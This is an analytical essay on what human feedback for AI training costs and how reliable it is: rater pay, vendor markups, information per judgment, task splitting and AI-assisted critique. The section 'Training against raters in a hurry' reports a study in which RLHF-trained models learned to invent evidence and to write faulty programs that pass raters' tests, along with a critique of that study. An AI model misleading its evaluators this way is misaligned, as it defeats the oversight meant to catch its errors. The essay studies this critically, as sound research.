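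These figures don't measure evaluation time. METR chooses tasks that a program can score, so a person may need almost no time to grade a 12-hour task from its set. At GDPval's checking ratio, a professional would need more than three hours to judge a task of the same length.

The time a person needs to complete a task is an uneven measure of how hard the task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. There is no reason to expect the time needed to evaluate AI work to track human time more closely.

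Epoch AI's analysis of the public code for Codex comes closer to everyday work. It covers 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would have needed for each one without AI, and Epoch AI took the median. It then added up these medians by day for each of 41 core contributors.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
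|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The first quarter's 2 percent is only two days, so the later quarters are better for comparison. Days with at least 24 hours' worth of work rose from about 3 in the third quarter of 2025 to about 69 in the second quarter of 2026.

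On the median pull request, the models' highest estimate of absolute time was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats the totals as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. This caveat matters less for reviewers, since someone has to check the code that exists even if no one would have written it by hand.

At GDPval's ratio of 27 percent, checking 24 hours' worth of code takes about six and a half hours. If that ratio is roughly right for code, reviewing the code from each of those 69 days would take most of another engineer's workday. A day's total may consist of one large change or a dozen small ones, and good tests could shorten the review considerably.

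## What expert raters are paid

The cost to an AI developer of six and a half hours of code review varies widely depending on the reviewer, and published pay figures are easy to misread. Adverts often give only a range or a maximum. Contract rates tend to be lower than the advertised figures, and contractors earn even less per hour if they have to wait for work or exceed a time limit. The developer pays the data vendor's markup on top of the contract rate.

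### Pay up to 2025

Workers in Kenya did some of the early work behind ChatGPT, labeling violent and abusive text for a safety filter, which is not quite the same job as judging a model's answers. Perrigo (2023), in Time's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that the outsourcing firm Sama paid them a take-home wage of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts with Sama, signed in late 2021, set a price of $12.50 an hour.

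Contractors in the United States earned several times as much as the Kenyan labelers. NBC News reported that those working on ChatGPT made $15 an hour (Ingram, 2023).

By 2025 the workforce included many professionals. In its *State of Global Hiring Report*, the payroll company Deel counted more than 70,000 AI trainers among the contracts on its platform. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026) gives part of the pay distribution: 30.3 percent earned $15 to $20 an hour, 19.1 percent earned $50 to $75, and 6.1 percent earned $100 or more. So at least a quarter earned $50 or more, while nearly a third earned about what OpenAI's American contractors had earned in 2023. The US median was $50 for men and $30 for women, which Deel attributes to men and women working in different specialisms.

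Adverts from the same year went much higher. In November 2025 the vendor Mercor was advertising contract work at $20 to $185 an hour. Its competitor Surge AI offered startup chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 for their time, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

### Advertised rates in late 2026

AITraining.jobs collects rates from the vendors' public job boards. On 4 December 2026 it found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Among roles open to US residents, the median for mathematics and science was $90 an hour, with medians of $37 at Invisible and $114 at AfterQuery. In law, medicine and finance, the range was from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI.

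Some of that spread comes from grouping doctors with accountants. Splitting the roles by profession narrows it, but not by much. (These figures also include roles outside the US.)

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

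A judgment in GDPval takes 109 minutes on average. For that time, a lawyer would earn $36 at the lowest of these medians and $256 at the highest. Lawyers paid at these two rates are probably not interchangeable, since platforms recruit in different countries and ask for different qualifications. Still, an estimate of the cost of legal feedback based on a single advert could easily be several times too high or too low.

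The median advertised rate across all kinds of AI training work was $50 an hour, based on 3,262 rates in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). For coding work, the median was $60 an hour, according to the site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026).

The site may earn a commission when someone signs up through its referral links, which would give it a reason to make the work look attractive. A bigger problem is that a job board shows offers rather than hours worked, so a listing that leads to one hire may count as much as one that leads to a thousand. Some listings are also old; AfterQuery had posted one of the "open" coding roles nine months earlier.

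The $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys that Bloomberg reported in October 2026 is also an advertised maximum, and is nearly three times the highest platform median for law. According to PYMNTS, the same report gave rates of $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* notes that such listings don't show how common the specialist work is or how steadily contractors can get paid hours. It also gives an average of $110 an hour at Mercor, without specifying whether that is averaged over listings, people or hours.

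### What the developer pays

Vendors rarely publish their prices, but Mercor's accounts give a good idea of the markup. Financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put the company's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of the first-half revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. 茄子 (2026) summarizes that report in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* and adds that about two thirds of revenue goes to contractors. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

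If contractors' pay is the only direct cost, a gross margin of g means that the buyer pays

m = 1 / (1 − g)

times the wage. At 33 percent, m is 1.49, which is where the markup of 1.5 in the earlier cost examples comes from. An hour that pays the rater $90 costs the developer about $134, and an hour at $400 costs nearly $600.

At the 2025 margin, the markup m was 1.37. The rise to 1.49 would make the same hour 9 percent more expensive for the developer even if the rater's pay didn't change. Mercor expects a margin of 46 percent next year and 56 percent in 2030, equivalent to markups of 1.85 and 2.27. Buyers of hourly work probably won't pay that much more. Mercor attributes part of the expected increase to a different mix of business. It has bought a company that builds simulated workplaces for agents, and hourly pay may be a smaller part of the cost of that product. Developers can also switch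 to another platform, and AITraining.jobs tracks 89 of them.

The markup used to be far larger. OpenAI paid Sama six to nine times what the Kenyan labelers took home. An expert paid $90 an hour through a vendor like Mercor earns at least 45 times as much as those labelers did, but the developer pays only about 11 times as much, $134 an hour instead of $12.50. The comparison is rough because the labelers' pay is counted after tax and Sama's price also covered supervisors, infrastructure and benefits. Still, wages alone overstate how much the price of an hour of human judgment has risen for developers.

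Mercor's contractors write prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria in addition to rating. The published figures don't separate rating from this other work, so Mercor's revenue doesn't measure how many judgments developers buy.

### Is pay rising for the same work?

Average hourly pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if experts do a larger share of the work. Suppose generalists work 80 percent of the hours at $20 an hour and experts work the other 20 percent at $100, for an average of $36. If experts come to work half the hours, the average rises to $60. If the generalists' rate also falls to $16, the average is still $58, or 61 percent higher than at the start, even though the experts' rate hasn't changed.

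In November 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 labelers at its peak, and offered contractors work on a similar project called Nova. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that the base rate fell from $21 an hour on Musen to $16 on Nova, a cut of 24 percent. In the offer email, Mercor justified the lower rate by citing steadier work and higher caps on weekly hours. One contractor who moved to Nova described the tasks as nearly identical, according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Mercor's head of communications called the claims inaccurate. Business Insider, which had seen the email ending Musen, reported that pay rates were dropping across major AI firms.

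There is little data on how expert pay has changed over time. In late 2025, Fast Company Middle East found Mercor advertising $90 to $120 an hour for legal experts and $160 to $185 for general practitioners in Ireland. A year later, platform medians ranged from $20 to $141 in law and from $37 to $180 in medicine and nursing. Because these figures cover different platforms and countries, they can't rule out a modest rise or fall, but they don't suggest a large increase. The $400 rate for civil rights attorneys isn't good evidence of one either, since nobody seems to have published an earlier rate for the same specialism.

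When the rate for a job title rises, the developer pays more for a judgment, but it may also be getting scarcer skills. Mercor product manager Osvald Nitski told Fast Company Middle East that software engineers now need experience in a niche programming language or very strong results in coding competitions.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that wages rise with the expertise a judgment needs, but little so far that any given expert gets more expensive each year. This difference matters for forecasts. If costs are rising because developers keep moving to harder work, they should level off once most raters are experts, whereas a general rise in experts' rates could continue.

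### Unpaid hours and cancelled projects

An hourly rate is a poor guide to income when the hours are unreliable. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a magazine feature, draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers. One of them, Katya, a former journalist, joined a Mercor project and was counting on the income to rent a flat. The project paused after her first two days, and Mercor soon cancelled it. A later project offered almost the same work for $8 an hour less, but she also had to find requests that the model would fail, in the same amount of time. Nearly everyone interviewed described rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay as a project went on.

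A retail specialist's time limit for trying to devise tasks that models couldn't do fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. If the work took eight hours under the final limit, she would earn 44 percent of her nominal rate. She turned off the time-tracking software and asked chatbots for help, which her employer forbade. Chris, a television writer, also switched off the timer to read instructions, and kept working without pay when he went over the limit. He feared losing the work because he had seen people disappear from the project after mentioning that a task had taken too long.

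This makes the evaluation times in vendors' records less trustworthy. A vendor that cuts the time limit lowers the price of a judgment even if the hourly rate stays the same, but raters may make up some of the lost time by working unpaid or using a chatbot. Estimates based on total pay have the same weakness. In Chen and colleagues' study, annotators' pay covered less than eight minutes per research report, but they could have spent longer without anyone recording it.

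Similar complaints extend beyond Mercor. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on US data workers, covers low wages, waiting for work and unpaid training time. Scale AI faces a lawsuit in California over alleged wage theft, according to *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry.

Experts with a well-paid job can refuse such conditions, but people who have lost their main source of income often can't. This probably helps explain why generalists' pay can fall while vendors still fill their projects. Lower pay may not save a vendor money if experienced raters leave and it has to train new ones.

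### How many qualified people there are

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts. But about 30,000 professionals, or 0.6 percent of the network, work on its platform in a given week, according to 科技迷M. The five million figure presumably includes many people who signed up but do little or no paid work.

Those who do work don't seem to work many hours. Two thirds of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 is about $409 million, or $525 a week for each of 30,000 people. That would pay for less than five hours a week at an average of $110 an hour, or ten and a half hours at $50. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes a hospital paediatrician in San Francisco who does ten hours a week.

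That may be enough for most purposes. InstructGPT needed 33,000 judgments. At 109 minutes each, that many expert judgments would take about 60,000 hours. Six hundred experts working ten hours a week could finish in ten weeks, or 1,800 experts if three people rated each item. Finding that many lawyers or software engineers is manageable, but it could be impossible in a narrow research field. Nitski says that Mercor sometimes has to look for named individuals because so few people in the world meet the requirements.

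The industry's recent growth also suggests that professionals in general are not scarce. In November 2025 Mercor was paying contractors over $1.5 million a day. By June 2026 its revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). If contractors still got two thirds of that, they were being paid about $3.7 million a day. If experts were scarce, more than doubling the payments in about seven months should have pushed up advertised rates noticeably, but there is no clear sign that it did. However, Mercor may have taken work from competitors, in which case industry-wide demand grew more slowly.

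A weak job market has helped vendors hold down generalists' pay. Job postings on Handshake, a careers site for students and recent graduates that now also recruits AI trainers, were down more than 16 percent in August 2025 from a year earlier, while applications per posting were up 26 percent, 科技迷M reports. If hiring recovers, vendors may have to pay generalists more.

The pay an expert will accept depends on what else they could do with the time. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2024 at about $73 an hour for lawyers, $64 for software developers and at least $115 for physicians. The median advertised rate for coding work, $60, is slightly below the median developer's wage, and contractors usually don't get paid leave or health insurance. Mercor's rate of $90 to $120 for legal experts was well above the median lawyer's wage.

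Offers to doctors are less generous. Outlier AI's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026) advertised up to $120 an hour, barely above the minimum pay for physicians in general, though radiologists are among the better-paid physicians. But the advert was open to applicants worldwide, including radiology assistants and residents, who are still in training. At that rate, a vendor can probably hire qualified people in the evenings or doctors in lower-wage countries, but not many American radiologists during their working day.

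Small buyers may have more trouble finding experts than large developers do. Sarah Gumpinger, whose company builds an AI feedback system for professional training, told Cunningham that the company needs fairly senior people from each field and that AI trainers are hard to find. A company like hers needs people who know both the profession and how to train a model, and it has no list of five million names to search.

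## What goes wrong when raters lack time or expertise

A company that can't find or afford enough experts can hire less qualified people or allow less time for each judgment. Whether that saves anything depends on the errors it adds. Hurried raters tend to make the same mistakes as each other, and these don't cancel out over many judgments the way random errors do.

### Facts that nobody checks

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured one such mistake in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They instructed language models to answer in a cautious or an assertive style, without telling the crowdworkers who marked the errors. Workers earned £0.60 for every two answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error. The researchers then carefully checked a subset themselves.

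| Style of the answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had about twice as many factual errors as the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers marked less than a third as many. (The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own count isn't neutral either.)

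Other crowdworkers scored the overall quality of answers. Refusing to answer lowered the score far more than a factual error did, and assertive answers scored higher. A reward model trained on such scores would probably learn to reward confidence. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, may show this effect. It sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same quality, though the models differed in other ways too.

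### Training against raters in a hurry

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide whether it was right, although reading the whole passage would take about 15. In the other task, raters had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write their own tests.

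Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The 45 raters then judged outputs from before and after training.

| Task and reward | Time limit | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
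|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 3 minutes | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 3 minutes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 10 minutes | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training. On the question task, they became better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, but judged them less accurately.

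In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a serious weakness in the study's code. During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models never received the passages. With no way to learn to answer correctly, the model could only learn to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

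In a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argue that the missing passages are realistic because people with limited time can't check a long text either. This is true of many expensive judgments, but it means the experiment only shows what can happen when whoever gives the reward has no way to tell right from wrong. It is poor evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect, since the model in the corrected version of the experiment earned more reward by being right.

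The concern remains plausible for work that raters can't check well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies it to AI-written research, where training on people's approval may leave mostly the errors that reviewers miss, and the volume of research pushes reviewers to work faster.

### How much does more time help?

Wen and colleagues used a single time limit for each task, so their results don't show how many errors a longer limit would have prevented. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected AI-generated annotations at their own pace, and total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. But slower workers were somewhat more accurate in a regression that controlled for their backgrounds and attitudes. Neither result shows whether more time prevents errors, because people may work slowly out of care or confusion. Testing this would require an experiment that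 assigns time limits at random.

In some evaluations, raters reach consistent verdicts even with a time limit. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents on freelance-style projects, asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes deciding whether a deliverable matched an accepted human one. After several rounds of revised instructions, they agreed at least 85 percent of the time. This is encouraging for pass-or-fail questions with a good example to compare against. But evaluators can easily agree if nearly every deliverable fails, and their agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts are right.

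### Expertise is harder to replace

More time does little for people who don't know the subject. The standard example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field answered 65 percent correctly, or 74 percent excluding questions they later recognised as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, even though they could use the web and spent over 30 minutes per question on average.

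GPQA's questions are deliberately hard to look up, so the gap is probably smaller in most professional work. GPQA also tests how well people answer questions, and judging someone else's answer can be easier.

A newer study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), tested judgment directly by asking high school graduates whether DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had correctly answered hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. When participants saw only the answer, they judged 54 percent of cases correctly, little better than chance. When the answer came with an argument in its favour, they approved 66 percent of answers, compared with 57 percent without one.

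Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures are less clear. Approval rose from 61 to 75 percent for correct answers, but only from about 54 to 57 percent for wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, the second change could easily be due to chance. The stronger finding is that accuracy stayed at about 60 percent or below with every type of explanation they tried.

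Hiring people who call themselves experts may not help either. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to work out what "they" referred to in a text, a task that is partly about linguistics. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for other crowdworkers and 80.8 percent for local students with a background in the subject. Real experts also miss a lot. Those in *EduPanel* (2026) caught only 44 percent of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos.

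### The price of a bit

Errors also raise the real price of a judgment, and one way to measure the increase is to calculate the price per bit of information. When a question has two equally likely answers, a rater's answer carries one bit if it is perfectly reliable and none if it is chosen by coin toss.

Suppose two raters are each right with probability p and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

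a = p² + (1 − p)²

which gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

GDPval's experts agreed 71 percent of the time, which makes p about 82 percent. The information in one judgment is then

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

or about 0.33 bits. At Patwardhan and colleagues' $86 per judgment, a bit costs about $260. At the $245 of the earlier example, which included a higher wage and a vendor's markup, it costs about $745.

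This calculation assumes that one output really is better, that each is equally likely to be the better one, that every comparison is equally hard, and that there are no ties. GDPval allowed ties, so the figures are only a rough guide. The calculation also assumes that raters' errors are independent, and this assumption matters most. If two raters both prefer the longer document, their shared bias will make them agree more often, and the formula will overestimate their accuracy.

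Each judgment provides much less information as a rater's accuracy drops. A rater who is right 81 percent of the time provides 0.30 bits per judgment, while one who is right 69 percent of the time provides 0.11. The less accurate rater is therefore better value only if each judgment costs well under half as much.

Hurried judgments are sometimes cheap for the information they provide. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers could take up to 20 minutes per comparison, but the median was under two. They preferred the document intended to be better 66.9 percent of the time, so each comparison provided about 0.08 bits of information. Yang and colleagues value most of the lawyers' time at $125 an hour. At that rate, a comparison costs $4, or about $48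 per bit, which is less than a fifth of GDPval's cost per bit.

Whether that is a bargain depends on whether the longer documents were actually better. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs with the relative lengths reversed, so that a weaker document that had been shorter was now longer, and vice versa. They estimate that about 66 percent of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If none of that reflected real quality, accuracy would be about 56 percent and each bit of information would cost around $420. The true figures are probably between these and the original ones, since a longer legal analysis may cover more of what a client needs.

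### How many raters are enough

A developer can also ask several people and use the majority answer. If three raters are each right with probability p, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). A similar calculation applies to larger groups.

| Raters per comparison | Majority right, if each rater is right 82% of the time | Cost at $86 each | Majority right, if each rater is right 67% of the time |
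|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | $86 | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | $258 | 74% |
| 5 | 96% | $430 | 79% |
| 7 | 98% | $602 | 83% |
| 11 | 99% | $946 | 88% |

Reaching 95 percent takes five of the better raters or 23 of the worse ones. The lawyers' results suggest that pooling judgments works. With about 17 judgments for each pair of quality levels, their combined rankings came close to the intended order (average rank correlation 0.91).

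Each extra vote on the same comparison adds less information than the one before. A majority vote of three raters provides about 0.59 bits for $258, or about $440 a bit, compared with $260 a bit for a single rater. For training, it is therefore usually better to spend the money on new comparisons, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

Shared errors make extra raters less useful still. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then n raters are worth about

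n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.25, no number of raters is worth more than four independent ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges worth about two independent votes, which would correspond to a correlation of 0.44. People with the same training and the same short deadline presumably share errors too, though perhaps not as many.

A developer may not notice when its data gets worse. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the labels in a public set of human comparisons and trained small reward models on the altered data. Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16 percent halved the average gap between that model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, and reversing about 33 percent did the same for a larger model. Reversing labels on close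 calls did far more damage than reversing them on clear ones, and a hurried rater is most likely to get the close calls wrong.

In a separate experiment, Wu showed 50 people the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice. They failed to notice 91 percent of the time, and many explained why it was better. So asking raters to justify their choices, as many projects do, is a weak check on whether they had good reasons.

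### Disagreement that more raters can't remove

The majority-vote table treats disagreement as error, but the same 71 percent agreement could arise without any error. Suppose that all experts agree on 42 percent of comparisons and split evenly on the other 58 percent because neither output is better. They would agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which is 71 percent of the total. Hiring more experts would then not help, because the clear cases need only one rater and the others have no right answer.

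Even three raters per comparison aren't enough to tell whether disagreement comes from random error or evenly split opinion, because either would produce a unanimous verdict 56.5 percent of the time. With five raters, 38 percent of verdicts would be unanimous if all the disagreement came from random error, compared with 46 percent if it all came from evenly split opinion. Real data probably contains some of each.

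Some disagreements clearly come from differences in preference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined conflicting judgments and found that people wanted different amounts of detail, layouts and ways of refusing a request. Adding raters gives a better estimate of how many people want each version, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. A reward model can represent a 60–40 split as a small difference in score, about 0.4 in the formula used for InstructGPT. That difference is the same whether everyone is nearly indifferent or two groups have strong and opposite views.

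*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether AI answers to health questions met specific criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Only 2.4 percent of the variation in their verdicts came from some physicians being stricter than others, so replacing the unusually strict or lenient ones would change little. Differences between physicians and between criteria left nearly 82 percent of the variation unexplained. Because the median number of physicians per case was two, it is hard to tell how much of that was carelessness and how much was a real difference of opinion.

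Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree. Uncertainty in the medical evidence itself did not make disagreement more likely, perhaps because physicians could agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. A developer might therefore gain more by paying someone to fix the question than by paying another physician to judge the answer. The gain would be limited, though, because these problems with the question explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

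## Splitting the task and giving raters AI help

A developer can reduce the work each rater has to do instead of paying for more raters or more time. Each rater can judge one short step of a long task, or judge the output with a model's help. In both cases a person still gives the verdict, whereas in AI feedback a model does.

### How to judge a book summary without reading the book

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Their labelers took over 12 hours to read a book and over an hour more to write a summary of it, so collecting thousands of judgments of whole-book summaries was out of the question. They divided the task like this:

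1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, where possible at a chapter or paragraph break. A typical book yields about 200 passages.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also gets its own summaries of the preceding passages, so that it has the story so far.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result. This gives about 20 second-level summaries per book.
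4. The model keeps summarising summaries until only one is left, usually after two more rounds.

Wu and colleagues had labelers judge one step at a time. The labelers saw the text the model had received at that step, either a passage or a set of joined summaries, and chose the better of two outputs based only on that text, not the book. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train a single model for every level. Since each step is a request to summarise a short text, training carried over between levels, and more training on passages also improved the second-level summaries.

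### Where the saving comes from

Sharing one reading among three comparisons cut the time per comparison by 55 percent, from 4 minutes to 1.8, which was less than the predicted 2.3. The extra saving probably came from reusing summaries, since the three comparisons involved three summaries instead of six. Because three summaries can be ranked in only six orders, the comparisons could provide at most 2.58 bits of information, about 14 percent less than the 3 bits possible from three unrelated comparisons.

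Wu and colleagues estimate that data on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per data point as data on single steps. Their labelers had time for 100,000 written summaries and comparisons of single steps, and could have covered at most 2,000 whole books in the same hours. The gap would be smaller if each reader judged many summaries of the same book, but the data would then cover even fewer books.

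Splitting the task does not by itself reduce the total time spent judging. At four minutes per comparison, making one for each of a book's 200 passages would take more than 13 hours, about as long as reading the book and judging the final summary. The method saved time because the labelers judged only a sample of the steps and the model generalised from them. Wu and colleagues trained one version only on the opening of each book (the first summary at the second level and the passages under it). It summarised whole books about as well as a version trained on steps from all parts of each book.

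A sample of typical steps may therefore be enough for training. It is much less useful for judging whether a particular report is sound, because the worst mistake may be in a part nobody sampled. For their final test, Wu and colleagues went back to whole books and had two labelers read each of 40 new ones. At 12 hours per book, that is 960 hours of reading.

### What the split loses

About 5 percent of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. They also scored lower than the outputs of any single step, because errors accumulate. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. A detail usually has to survive four rounds of summarising to reach the final version. If each round had a 90 percent chance of keeping it, it would have a 66 percent chance of surviving all four.

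A labeler who judges one step can't catch an error from the step before, because they are checking against the faulty summary. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let labelers consult the original book, but they wanted people and the model to do the same task, and GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Models can now read a whole book at once, but a labeler still needs extra time to go back and check it.

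Other errors come from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and described a marriage proposal.

Training on steps from the whole tree did not help, and the last large model trained this way was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this. One of their suspicions was that the input summaries at the upper levels were too poor for labelers to make good judgments, since labelers agreed less when the input was less coherent. They also could not rule out a bug. Their results are therefore good evidence that cheap judgments of small steps can train a useful summariser, but not that training on judgments of the upper steps improves the summary of the whole book.

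### Critiques written by a model

Even when a text is short, a rater has to find its flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to point them out. Raters looked for flaws in short summaries that answered a question about a longer text. Those who also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore, reported about 50 percent more flaws than those who didn't.

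Some of those flaws might not have been real. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and then judge other labelers' critiques. Labelers with help found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent without help. The writers considered 71 percent of the critiques from assisted labelers valid, compared with 73 percent from unassisted labelers. Assisted labelers wrote more critiques, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and false ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

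OpenAI later built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and then rated critiques of that code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on those ratings. Contractors who reviewed code typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer, and without help they caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT did.

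Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, though more than contractors working alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

Critiques can also help identify which answers are worth checking again. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24 percent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to 6 percent of the "flawless" answers. At those rates, finding one bad answer takes about 4 checks of flagged answers or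 17 checks of random ones. Some of the difference may be due to critiques persuading people to lower their ratings, since nobody had an independent record of which answers were bad.

If a critique is too hard to check, a person could judge a critique of it instead. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, giving 32 graduates hard multiple-choice questions. In mathematics, the graduates got 44 percent right unaided and 69 percent right after seeing two answers from a stronger AI model. They got 70 percent right when they also saw the model's critiques of those answers, and 66 percent with another layer of critiques. The model scored 63 percent on its own. Most of the benefit came from seeing the model's answers, and there is little sign that extra layers helped.

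### When raters trust the help too much

Raters can correct a model's mistakes only if they don't simply accept its verdicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. They had crowdworkers check whether sentences from the chatbot Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, and different groups of crowdworkers saw different parts of this output.

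On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people without help were right 69.3 percent of the time. Showing people search results and quotations raised this to 73.3 percent, improving accuracy when the fact-checker's verdict was right without lowering it when the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right but worse than people without help when it was wrong, so their accuracy did not improve significantly overall.

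Even the quotations stopped helping once the crowdworkers had more practice. In a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75 to 83 percent, and showing the fact-checker's full output on the hard sentences made people less accurate. A developer with a stable group of raters might do better to train them than to build them an assistant, though training is expensive too. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a project in which people and models write video captions together. New annotators needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training, which cost more than the annotation itself.

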